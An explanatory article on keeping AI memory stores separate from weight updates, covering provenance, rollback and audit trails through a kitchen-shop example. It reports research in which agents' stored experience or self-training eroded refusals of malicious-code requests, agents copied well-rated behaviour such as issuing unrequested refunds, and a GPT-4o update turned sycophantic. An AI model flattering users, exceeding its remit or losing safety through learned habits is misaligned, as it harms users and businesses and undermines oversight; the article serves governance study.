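# Separating Stored Experience from Retraining in AI Systems That Learn After Release: Provenance for Learned Updates

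## What does a deployed AI system keep from experience, and where?

A self-learning system is a deployed AI system whose own earlier use changes its later behaviour. The system can store records of past work and consult them later, or its developer can train the underlying model on those records, which changes the model itself. The two can look alike from outside. For example, an assistant that greets a returning customer in Portuguese may have a note in that customer's file, or training may have given it a tendency to use Portuguese. Somebody can find, read and delete the note because it is a line of text, whereas the tendency is a pattern in the billions of numbers that make up the model.

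### Weights, and why developers freeze them

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. For each adjustment, software runs an example through the network, scores how far the prediction missed (engineers call this score the loss), and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The trained weights determine how the model responds to any input. A saved copy of the weights at one moment is called a checkpoint.

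Most developers stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it, which makes it a frozen model. Telling a chat assistant that it did well doesn't change its weights. Transformer argues that this is for the best for now. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could push a public model towards racist output, and well-meaning ones would probably erode its earlier training.

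Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on something new overwrites what the same weights did before. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a technical guide, describes a 1989 demonstration in which a small network learned the sums that involve one, and then the sums that involve two. The second round of training made it get the first sums wrong. A developer can avoid this by retraining on all the old and new data together, but that is slow and expensive for a large model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining after every session is far too expensive, and that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller set of data) on a few recent interactions also erodes general abilities.

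### How a frozen model can still improve

A model's answer depends on its weights and on its context, the text it processes at that moment. When Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember a user, Transformer explains, software has put chat information in a separate database and supplies it when needed, much like a file attachment. The same method works for lessons, solved cases and step-by-step procedures. Stored experience means records, summaries, lessons or skills that are kept outside the weights and added to the context by software. The database or set of files that holds them is the memory store.

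Chen and colleagues, at Mila and Google DeepMind, measured how much an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, can improve without changes to its weights. They froze the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash and tested three methods that change the text and code around the model. ReasoningBank turns finished tasks into short memory items and retrieves the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the agent's standing instructions. Meta-Harness edits the instructions, the memory and skill files, and the program code that runs the agent. Each method worked through streams of tasks, including database queries and simulated science experiments, in blocks of 50 training tasks. The only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. By the end, accuracy on separate test tasks, averaged over four streams, had risen by 3.7 percentage points with GEPA, 2.5 with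 ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness.

Those averages are small for test sets of 50 to 90 tasks per group, and they hide a much larger change in one stream. Its first block required the agent to ask the user for missing details, and its second penalised needless questions. GEPA had raised accuracy on the asking tasks by 15.5 points after the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second. Later edits to the shared instructions had compressed or overwritten the earlier ones, while the model's weights stayed the same. Freezing a model therefore protects its original training but not the lessons the system stores outside the weights.

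### The places where experience persists

The place where a lesson is stored is easy to misidentify, because all stored text passes through the context on its way to the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes classifying state by where it physically persists, regardless of how it looks in use. A note that software fetches from a database is still database memory while it is in the context. By that rule, an assistant or agent has five main places to keep experience. In the table, "operator" means the business that runs the assistant.

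| Place | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | The user, the model and any tools it calls | Until the session ends, or until software trims or summarises it | One user, in one conversation |
| Memory store | The model or the software around it; sometimes staff | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes the entry | Usually one user; everyone, if the operator shares the store |
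| Instruction and skill files | The operator's staff, or an agent that revises its own files | Until the next edit | Everyone whom the operator serves with those files |
| Adapter | Whoever runs the training: developer, vendor or customer | Until someone detaches or replaces it | Everyone whose requests run through it |
| Full weights | The model's developer | Until a new version takes over | Everyone who uses that version |

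The context takes in new information almost at once and loses it almost as easily. Long conversations crowd it, so software often replaces old passages with summaries, and whatever the summary leaves out is gone from the context. (Models also hold intermediate calculations about text they have already processed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts these as a separate place. They work only with the model that made them, and people can hardly read them.)

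A memory store outlives the session, and an operator can correct or date one entry without changing the others. An old entry may remain intact in the database but be effectively forgotten, because it ranks so low in search results that the model never receives it. Instruction and skill files also consist of text or code, but the agent typically uses them on every task, or on every task of one type, so a bad line in them affects more tasks than a bad memory entry does.

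An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that an engineer can attach to a model or remove from it. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, where the printed recipes stay the same but the cook follows the note. One adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers make their own adapters for Gemini, so a customer's training run can change how the product behaves while the base model stays frozen in the strict sense. Any training that changes the original weights or an adapter's weights is a weight update.

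*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, arranges much the same places by depth. Memory and skills lie near the surface, the agent's control code lies below them, and the weights lie deepest. A deeper lesson can influence more decisions but is harder to attribute or reverse. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, once training has spread an experience across the weights, nobody can easily say where it begins and ends, so tracing, expiring or deleting that one record becomes much harder than in a database. However, a lesson in the weights works without any lookup and may carry over to cases unlike the one it came from. The boundary between memory and weights is not always clear, since some newer designs, such as Google's Titans, build the memory out of weights that change during use.

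### Fast and slow learning

The idea of pairing a fast store with slowly changing weights comes from brain research. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems. In this theory, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly and keeps them largely separate. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes gradually and builds general knowledge from a mix of old and new experiences.

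Part of their case was a simulation, which AI Engineer summarises. A network that already held a body of knowledge had to learn about penguins, birds that swim but cannot fly. Concentrated training on penguins disrupted its other concepts. When the penguin facts were mixed in with the earlier material, there was less disruption, but learning took longer. The simulation shows why it is hard for a single network with one learning speed to add new facts without disrupting old ones. However, the two conditions also differed in total exposure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing, and it cannot settle how brains work.

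A memory store corresponds fairly well to the hippocampus, and the weights to the neocortex. The analogy is weakest in how experience moves between them. In the theory, the brain routinely replays earlier experiences to the slow-learning neocortex, whereas in an AI system somebody has to build that step and choose what goes through it. This step, called consolidation, trains the weights on stored experience so that the system can apply the lesson without looking it up.

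### What people mean by "learning"

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines continuous learning, also called continual or lifelong learning, as "incremental training" of a system that takes place "on an ongoing basis during the operation phase". The definition is still in force. SIST's Slovenian edition of July 2026 includes it, using the text as corrected in December 2025.

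Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, define retraining as updating a previously trained model on newer or additional data. A calendar date, a fall in performance or a manager's decision can trigger it. Retraining is therefore an event that ends with a new version of the model, while continuous learning has no natural stopping point. The distinction blurs when a developer retrains in small, constrained steps, which Afdideh and colleagues accept is effectively continual learning. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course text on a European Union site, distinguishes quick incremental retraining, which risks catastrophic forgetting, from full retraining, in which the developer rebuilds the model from scratch.

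Both definitions require training, which means adjusting weights. An assistant that only writes notes to a database does not learn continuously in this sense, however much it improves. Transformer also holds that such an assistant cannot actually learn from its mistakes.

Many people use "continuous learning" or "continual learning" more loosely. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) uses "continuous learning" for extending a model's context to new use cases. According to AI Engineer, the first version of a test called Continual Learning Bench compared saved conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories and notepads, but included no method that updates weights. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) says people confuse "self-learning" with continuous learning, and reserves "self-learning" for learning without human supervision. Regulators also use the terms "adaptive" and "locked".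 *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* applies "adaptive" to systems that keep updating and "locked" to systems whose maker has frozen them. Afdideh and colleagues find that "fine-tuning" can mean changing all the weights, some of them, or only an adapter.

A buyer told that a product "learns from every conversation" still needs to know whether this changes a text file, a database entry, an adapter or the model. It therefore helps to use "self-learning system" for memory, retraining or both, and to specify which applies in each case. Storage alone does not count as learning, a limit that Zhou and colleagues also set for their coding agents. If a firm logs every chat but never uses the logs, its assistant has learned nothing from them.

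### Provenance, lineage and audit trail

In an AI system, the provenance of a memory or weight update is the record of its sources, the process that made it and who approved it. A similar record for a pot of soup would be a label that lists the ingredients, the recipe, the cook and the supervisor who approved it for serving.

In an AI system, lineage links a derived item, such as a summary or a checkpoint, back to everything that went into it. The lineage of a summary of five chats includes those five chats. The lineage of a checkpoint may include an earlier checkpoint, a training set and thousands of logged conversations, some of which may contain summaries of still older ones.

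A deployed AI system may also keep an audit trail, a time-ordered log of writes, reads, changes and approvals from which a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. A school kitchen's log might similarly show that a delivery arrived at 7:10, the stock went into the cold room, the supervisor signed, and soup went out to the younger classes at noon.

Now the butcher recalls Friday's bones. The label on the pot lists only stock, so the school could not tell from the label alone that the soup is affected. The lineage connects the recalled delivery to the soup, but only the diary shows which children ate it. The diary's serving entries correspond to reads in an AI system, the occasions when software supplied a memory to the model. A log that records only what went into the store omits these reads.

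### A running example

In this invented example, an online kitchen shop runs a support assistant on a frozen model rented from a vendor. Customers can rate each chat. The assistant's software looks for patterns in the well-rated chats and writes short lessons into a memory store shared by all of the shop's conversations. In March it stores the lesson "offering a refund early earns good ratings." From then on, when a customer complains, the software fetches that lesson and adds it to the model's context, and the assistant offers refunds sooner than before.

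The lesson is correct about ratings, but it leaves out whether the customers were owed refunds and what the refunds cost the shop.

Three months later, in June, the vendor trains an adapter on the assistant's logs and attaches it to the model. This is not unusual. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes an industrial cycle in which signals from deployment trigger new training, followed by evaluation and then release or rollback, and it includes adapters among the items that developers keep in numbered versions. The logs contain three months of chats in which the assistant had the March lesson in its context, offered refunds early and received good ratings.

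Admission is the decision to let an item of stored experience into training. The vendor chose the logs, which contained the effects of the refund lesson, but nobody at the shop or the vendor decided to admit the lesson itself. If the vendor were confident that the adapter had absorbed the lesson, it could take the note out of the memory store's search results, a step called release (distinct from a product release). If the shop regretted the lesson, it could try rollback, which returns a memory store or a set of weights to an earlier saved state. Or it could ask for unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data.

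Whether the June adapter learned the habit depends on how the vendor chose and weighted the chats. The shop's staff can read the March note in the memory store, but they have no comparable way to inspect the adapter.

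## Why keep stored experience apart from changes to the weights?

Suppose the kitchen shop's manager finds in July that refunds have doubled since the spring. She wants to find out what changed, undo it, and explain it to the owner. If the March lesson is the cause, she can search the memory store for "refund", read the line and delete it, and the next customer's chat will run without it. If she is wrong, she can put the line back.

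If the June adapter is the cause, there is no stored line for her to find. She can send the assistant the same fifty complaints with the adapter attached and then detached, and compare how often it offers a refund, but the result covers only those fifty complaints. If the adapter is responsible, detaching it stops the habit but also discards whatever else it learned from three months of chats, such as the names of the shop's products. To remove only the refund habit, the vendor would have to train a new adapter without the chats that taught it, or attempt unlearning.

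| What the manager needs to know | Item in the memory store | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone read the change? | Yes, as text | No. Staff can only test behaviour before and after |
| Can anyone remove one item? | Yes, though summaries made from it may survive | Not directly. An earlier checkpoint loses everything learned since |
| Whom does it affect? | Anyone whose request retrieves it | Everyone whose requests run through those weights |
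| How fast does it take effect? | From the next request | After a training run and a release |
| What else can it alter? | Other requests for which the software wrongly retrieves it | Potentially any answer |

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that a reviewer can see what a system stored without knowing how strongly that memory will shape later decisions. Even so, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on running language models safely in practice, treats easy correction as the chief advantage of memory outside the model.

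Weights are easier to review in one respect, because a developer can test a checkpoint, number it and serve exactly that version for months. A memory store that passed its tests on Monday may hold forty new lessons by Friday. Changes to the store take effect at once, which lets the manager correct it quickly but also lets a bad lesson reach customers before anyone has looked at it.

A single log of "things the assistant learned" therefore wouldn't help her much, because she couldn't tell from an entry such as "learned to offer refunds early" whether to delete a line, detach an adapter or do both.

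### Layered mutability

Tallam tries to put this comparison into numbers. The framework divides an agent that persists and changes over time into five layers:

- Pretraining is the first, very large round of training, which gives a model its general abilities.
- Post-training alignment is the later training that shapes its default behaviour and its refusals.
- Self-narrative consists of files that describe the agent's role and character in plain words, and that some agents can edit.
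- Memory is the stored experience, together with the rules by which the agent decides what to keep.
- Weight-level adaptation covers fine-tuning and adapters that result from the agent's own activity.

Three of the five layers physically consist of weights, set by pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning respectively. Tallam separates these layers because different people set them and they change at different speeds.

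Each layer gets a governance load, g, a rough score for how hard it is to oversee:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

The mutation rate, μ, is how often the layer changes. Downstream coupling, c, is how strongly a change to the layer affects later behaviour. Reversibility, r, is how far people can undo a change, so 1 − r grows as undoing gets harder. Observability, o, is how well people can see the change. All four range from 0 to 1. A small constant, ε, set here to 0.05, keeps the score from growing without limit when observability is close to zero.

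| Layer | What a reviewer can do | μ | o | r | c | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Evaluate the model from outside | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Run safety evaluations on the model | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | Compare versions, approve, revert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Memory | Read the contents, review what the agent keeps | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
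| Weights and adapters | Save checkpoints, test behaviour, require outside approval | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

For memory, the numerator is 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.364 and the denominator is 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, which gives 0.61. For weights, the numerator is 0.20 × 1.00 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.18 and the denominator is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which gives 0.90. Memory's numerator is about twice as large, but weights still score higher because people can see so little of what changed in them, which makes the denominator for weights only a third of memory's.

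These inputs are illustrative guesses. Tallam measured none of them and calls the score a conceptual instrument, "not a calibrated benchmark". A modest change to any of several inputs reverses the order of the top two. Raising the observability of weights from 0.15 to 0.25 drops their load to 0.60, just below memory's. Raising their reversibility from 0.10 to 0.40 also puts them below memory, and a developer who keeps good checkpoints could reasonably claim 0.40 or more. Lowering their mutation rate from 0.20 to 0.13 is enough too, and a vendor that trains one adapter in half a year might well belong below 0.13. Cutting memory's observability from 0.55 to 0.35 also reverses the order, because it raises memory's load to 0.91.

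The gap between these two layers and the other three is more robust. Even with a reversibility of 0.90, memory would score 0.09, still above post-training alignment. Self-narrative is the doubtful case because its very low score depends on a reversibility of 0.95. With the reversibility assigned to memory, it would score 0.31. In Tallam's small rollback experiment, restoring an agent's original self-description left much of its changed behaviour in place.

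The formula helps separate the reasons memory and weights are each hard to oversee, but operators can't use it to decide which needs more oversight. Memory changes often, and people can see and undo comparatively little of a weight update. Tallam recommends reviewing an agent at the pace of the deepest layer that changes. A system that only writes memories would get frequent reviews, and one that also trains would get checkpoints with outside tests.

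### Frozen weights and unsafe behaviour

The weight layer of a frozen model has a mutation rate of zero, so its load is also zero. But the model still doesn't stay as safe as it was at release as it collects memories.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with SE-Agent, a coding agent running on a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and distilled strategies from its past attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, once without memory and once with those strategies in its context. Refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) without memory to 87 (54.4%) with it, while requests that produced the harmful result rose from 1 (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). In the other 40 cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful result.

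The strategies came from ordinary software repair, and they raised the agent's success rate on a sample of 50 software problems from 46% to 60%. An operator who tracked only that figure would have concluded that the memory store was a success.

This was one agent on one model, and the strategies also made the prompt longer, which alone could have affected the agent's behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven frozen models memories from harmless web and household tasks and then ran three safety tests. Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On one test of web tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions.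 The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase.

Zhao and colleagues also read the cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories responsible were plain instructions for completing a task, with no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless by itself. When the researchers let the agent store its refusals as well, it became safer but began to refuse harmless requests.

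These experiments showed a problem similar to the kitchen shop's March lesson. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and their ratings. None of the seven models they tested behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them the models often harmed the customer or the business by copying whatever had scored well. One service agent, asked only about the exchange policy, issued a refund. In one run, a judging model counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 for GPT-5 and 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers wrote the histories to elicit unsafe behavior, so these rates don't show how often a real memory store would contain such a pattern. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

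In a more natural version, a customer-service agent built up its own memories over 100 simulated rounds and was tested with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. Ten queries are a crude measure, but the researchers could use the logs to trace the collapse to a particular event.

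### Self-training and safety

Shao and colleagues also found losses after weight updates, which built up gradually. They tested four models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. On HarmBench, which contains 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 points. On the malicious-code requests, refusals fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in the smaller of two coding models and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the larger. A separate computer-use agent, trained on tasks it set for itself, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of tests, up from 39.5%. It became much worse at avoiding phishing sites but improved on tests involving CAPTCHAs.

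When the researchers examined the Absolute Zero training material for one of these models, they found only harmless coding tasks, so a reviewer who read every record before training would have had nothing to reject. When they used the correct solutions for ordinary fine-tuning, safety fell further, to 52.25% on HarmBench, compared with 63.5% after the original method. Reading the training records is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to test the trained model.

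*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) adds newer evidence from three model families, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Under two self-training methods, refusal rates fell by roughly 25 points over 500 training steps, to around 70–75%. The paper predicts a further decline with longer training, but this is a guess, since it also reports that the rates were levelling off by the end of the 500 steps.

These results don't show whether memory is more or less dangerous than training, because Shao and colleagues used different models for the two sets of experiments, and the self-trained coding models refused far fewer malicious requests to begin with.

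The attempted repairs are a better comparison. For memory, Shao and colleagues added an instruction that told the agent to treat retrieved memories as reference material and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, while the agent still solved 60% of the software problems. In the cases with tempting histories, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. For a self-trained model, the researchers needed a new round of training on 1,000 examples that contrast safer and less safe answers. This raised its rate of safe responses on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training.

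Neither repair restored the original level of safety. An operator could always empty the memory store, which returns a frozen model to its starting state but loses its performance gains. Restoring a saved checkpoint has the same effect on a self-trained model. Shao and colleagues recommend an unalterable log of every change an agent makes to itself, saved versions, a rollback procedure that staff have tested, and safety tests before any changed component goes live.

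### When more memory makes the work worse

Stored experience can also make an agent perform worse. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a stream of tasks from a collection of 450 coding problems. They tried two existing methods that keep adding entries to a memory store, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (which saves reusable routines). At intervals, they retested the agent on the first 50 tasks and tested it on 50 tasks it had never seen. Both methods helped at first, but by the end the agent did worse on both sets with either method than with no memory.

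Song and colleagues suggest two possible causes but isolate neither. New entries may crowd older, useful ones out of the search results. The agent may also misjudge an attempt, draw a wrong lesson from it, and then retrieve that lesson repeatedly.

Their own method, Hippo, tries to address both. The agent attempts each task eight times with the same memory. The same model, acting as a judge, picks out attempts that failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons. The software compares the attempts, drafts a lesson that states when it applies, and checks it against similar stored entries. It can then discard the draft, add it, or replace existing entries with it. Song and colleagues call this last step consolidation, but unlike consolidation into the weights, it only edits text.

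After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, 24 and 22 points more than the better of the two older methods on each set. It held 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. A version of Hippo that only added entries solved 72% and 66%. Each set had only 50 tasks, so one task counts for two percentage points, and all the runs used one model and one task order, so the exact margins may not hold in other settings. Chen and colleagues measured a small average gain from ReasoningBank on other tasks with another model, which suggests that accumulating entries doesn't always hurt performance.

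Letting the model edit its stored entries freely didn't solve the problem either. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the model succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory and 72.9% with Hippo. Success fell to 54.6% when the model could rewrite and merge existing entries in place, and was 70.1% when it only added entries. An operator who wants to keep a store useful therefore needs to know which entries replaced which, and what the old ones contained.

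### Can notes replace training?

Many researchers would say this effort is misplaced, because real competence requires changes to the weights and a memory store is a workaround. Transformer compares a frozen model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and can only check his notes and the clues tattooed on his body. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that models' inability to learn continually was a major bottleneck to general intelligence and would remain one for years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed.

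A note helps only if the software finds it, and even Hippo often doesn't. Song and colleagues examined 363 WebArena requests for which the store held a lesson from the same type of task, and Hippo selected such a lesson 75.2% of the time. For another 389 requests with no such lesson, it correctly supplied nothing 62.0% of the time and otherwise gave the agent a lesson from another type of task. A matching task type is only a rough guide to whether a lesson is useful, but a skill in the weights doesn't depend on a search that could miss it.

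Retrieval also has running costs. On WebArena, Hippo raised the average cost of a task from $1.93 to $2.17, about 12%. Both figures cover eight attempts at each task, which Hippo needs for comparison, so an operator who would otherwise attempt each task once would pay several times more. Abbas and colleagues add that a store can give the model stale or poisoned material, and that researchers have shown how outsiders can extract private data from an agent's memory.

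Training can produce large gains. In the results Shao and colleagues collected, self-training raised the smaller coding model's score on a mathematics test from 54.0% to 72.6%, but that model learned from problems it had invented, not from records of use. None of these experiments compares training a model on a body of experience with giving the same model that experience as notes, a comparison that would settle the matter.

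Others doubt that continual learning matters so much. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects that larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from human learners, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models without continual learning could still transform the world. Hippo's notes improved a strong model on both coding and web tasks, which modestly supports their view. The result is weaker evidence that notes could teach a model an entirely new kind of skill. Adapters may not be enough for that either, since, in Transformer's comparison, no reasonable number of sticky notes would turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

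The case for training seems right about the limits of notes, but a system can keep separate records and still have its weights updated. Abbas and colleagues propose an arrangement that uses both. Recent facts, preferences and unfinished work stay in a fast memory that staff can correct at once. Patterns that prove stable over time may justify a weight update, which happens less often and with regression tests to check that the new version still does what the old one did. A set of rules between the two governs what the system may store, who can retrieve it and when it expires. Abbas and colleagues report no experiments, and they accept that the arrangement eases but does not remove the conflict between learning quickly and staying reliable. Systems that combine memory with training particularly need such rules because experience routinely passes from one to the other.

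The kitchen shop might keep prices and delivery times in the memory store, since they change every week, and train a new adapter to tell a sauté pan from a saucepan. Abbas and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of requests through the old and new versions and counting how many get a different type of outcome, such as no answer or a handover to a person instead of an answer. Offering a refund and explaining the returns policy both count as answers, so the shop would have to count refund offers separately to catch the habit that worries the manager.

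## What goes wrong when the two are confused?

Suppose the count of refund offers confirms the manager's suspicion, and the assistant now offers refunds far more often than in February. She still doesn't know whether the March note or the June adapter caused the increase, and confusing the two can lead to three errors. She may undo a change that wasn't the cause. She or the vendor may credit an improvement to the wrong change. They may also both rely on a safety test run before the assistant's memory or weights changed.

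### Undoing the wrong change

If the manager deletes the March note but the adapter has learned the habit, the assistant will keep offering early refunds. Customers will keep rating those chats well, so the shop's software may write the same lesson again. Detaching the adapter when the note was to blame won't stop the early refunds either, and the shop will lose the adapter's product knowledge.

Tallam's rollback experiment measured how much of a change to an agent can survive when someone restores only its most visible part. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and had a self-description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. An edited version replaced these with instructions to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited version was in use, Tallam repeatedly sent the agent messages from a user who wanted speed, including a request to remember that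 momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent decided which of these exchanges to store.

Four versions of the agent then answered the same five questions about risky office decisions, such as whether to sign a contract with a vague clause or release a barely tested software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7.

| Version | Self-description | Stored memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
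|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the self-description but not the memory left 68% of the shift towards the decisive style in place, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. Tallam calls the share of a change that remains after a rollback the hysteresis ratio. For thoroughness it is 94%, so the ratio depends a good deal on the score used.

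The experiment used only five questions and one family of models, and its judge could see which self-description was in force. No weights changed, so it shows only that restoring one piece of text doesn't undo the effects of another. Tallam didn't test an agent that received the same messages under its original self-description, so the results don't show whether the edit affected what the agent stored. The user had also openly asked for quick answers, so an agent that remembered this and complied was arguably doing its job.

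Deleting the stored messages as well would have returned Tallam's agent to the control version, since nothing else had changed. Deletion is no longer enough once somebody has trained the weights on chats that the memory influenced. Tallam calls this a ratchet because the longer people wait to revert a change, the more of the rest of the system it has affected.

Even when memory is clearly the cause, deleting one suspicious line may not be enough. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a model kept condensing its own text memory and ended up doing worse than with no memory. The damage grew with the amount written and didn't come from any single bad entry. The agents with ever-growing stores that Song and colleagues tested also did worse than agents with no memory.

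### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A case from 2025 involved both training and memory. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave its account of the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

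OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

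OpenAI had seen cases in which users' stored memories made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention stored memory. The evidence therefore suggests that the sycophancy was mainly a training failure, though memory may have made it worse for some users.

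The repair also had two parts. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring a model doesn't edit users' stored memories, and neither post mentions any change to them. Any memories that had contributed to the problem presumably stayed in place, though the restored model was less likely to flatter.

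The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, so OpenAI couldn't easily tell which change had had which effect. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy, so they did not detect the problem. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

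### Crediting a gain to the wrong cause

A rising score can mislead people just as badly as a falling one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLink-Bench*, tested five agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent, on long streams of linked tasks. They compared three conditions:

- Reset wipes the agent's files and memory before each task.
- Frozen keeps them but switches off any learning procedure that runs after a task.
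- Evolving keeps them and allows the learning procedure to run, if the framework has one.

The learning procedures changed prompts, memory, skills and control code. A higher score under Evolving than under Frozen did not always mean that learning had helped. DeepSeek Harness rose from 72.92 to 80.63 out of 100 on practical tasks, and ZCode rose from 71.34 to 77.29, although neither framework had a learning procedure. Hermes did have one, and its score with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 51.13 to 64.98, but an audit of its saved learning state found no changes.

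Adaptive Auto-Harness, which updated its saved state frequently, gained only 1.23 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 4.94 with GLM-5.3. Gains of this size are hard to attribute to learning when frameworks that learned nothing gained more. Chen, Lu and colleagues combined runs from different software versions and didn't repeat them to measure chance variation, and they rightly decline to treat the differences as effects of learning.

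Access to old material can also be mistaken for learning. With learning switched off, the OpenCode framework using GPT-6.1 Terra scored 45.31 on tests of facts and rules with its state wiped and 81.68 with its state kept. Many of these tasks depended on a rule that the user had given earlier and didn't repeat, so the agent was unlikely to succeed without its history. On practical tasks, keeping the state raised the score by only 0.07 points.

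Second attempts also cause confusion. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 workplace tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. Giving agents feedback after a failed attempt and one chance to revise raised the share of levels completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. That figure includes the benefit of simply trying again, so it doesn't show how much the agents carried over to later work. In *EvoLink-Bench*, agents eventually passed roughly a quarter of the tasks they retried, although no learning procedure ran between attempts.

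The complaints the system handles may also change. If the kitchen shop sold a faulty batch of pans in June, refunds would rise with or without the note and the adapter. AI Engineer suggests running the earlier and updated checkpoints on a fixed set of old cases and a set of current ones. If both versions offer more refunds on July's complaints than on February's, the change in complaints explains at least part of the rise.

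An average over all tasks can hide a loss across most of them. The coding agent Codex scored 3.46 points higher under Evolving than under Frozen across 290 practical tasks. When Chen, Lu and colleagues removed the 50 tasks that involved one charting tool, Codex scored 1.68 points lower under Evolving.

### Relying on a test of an earlier system

Suppose the vendor tests the June adapter with an empty memory store, and it passes. The shop then attaches the adapter to an assistant with forty stored notes. The vendor's result is accurate, but nobody has tested the assistant that customers use. By August the assistant has sixty notes, so even a test of the June combination would be out of date.

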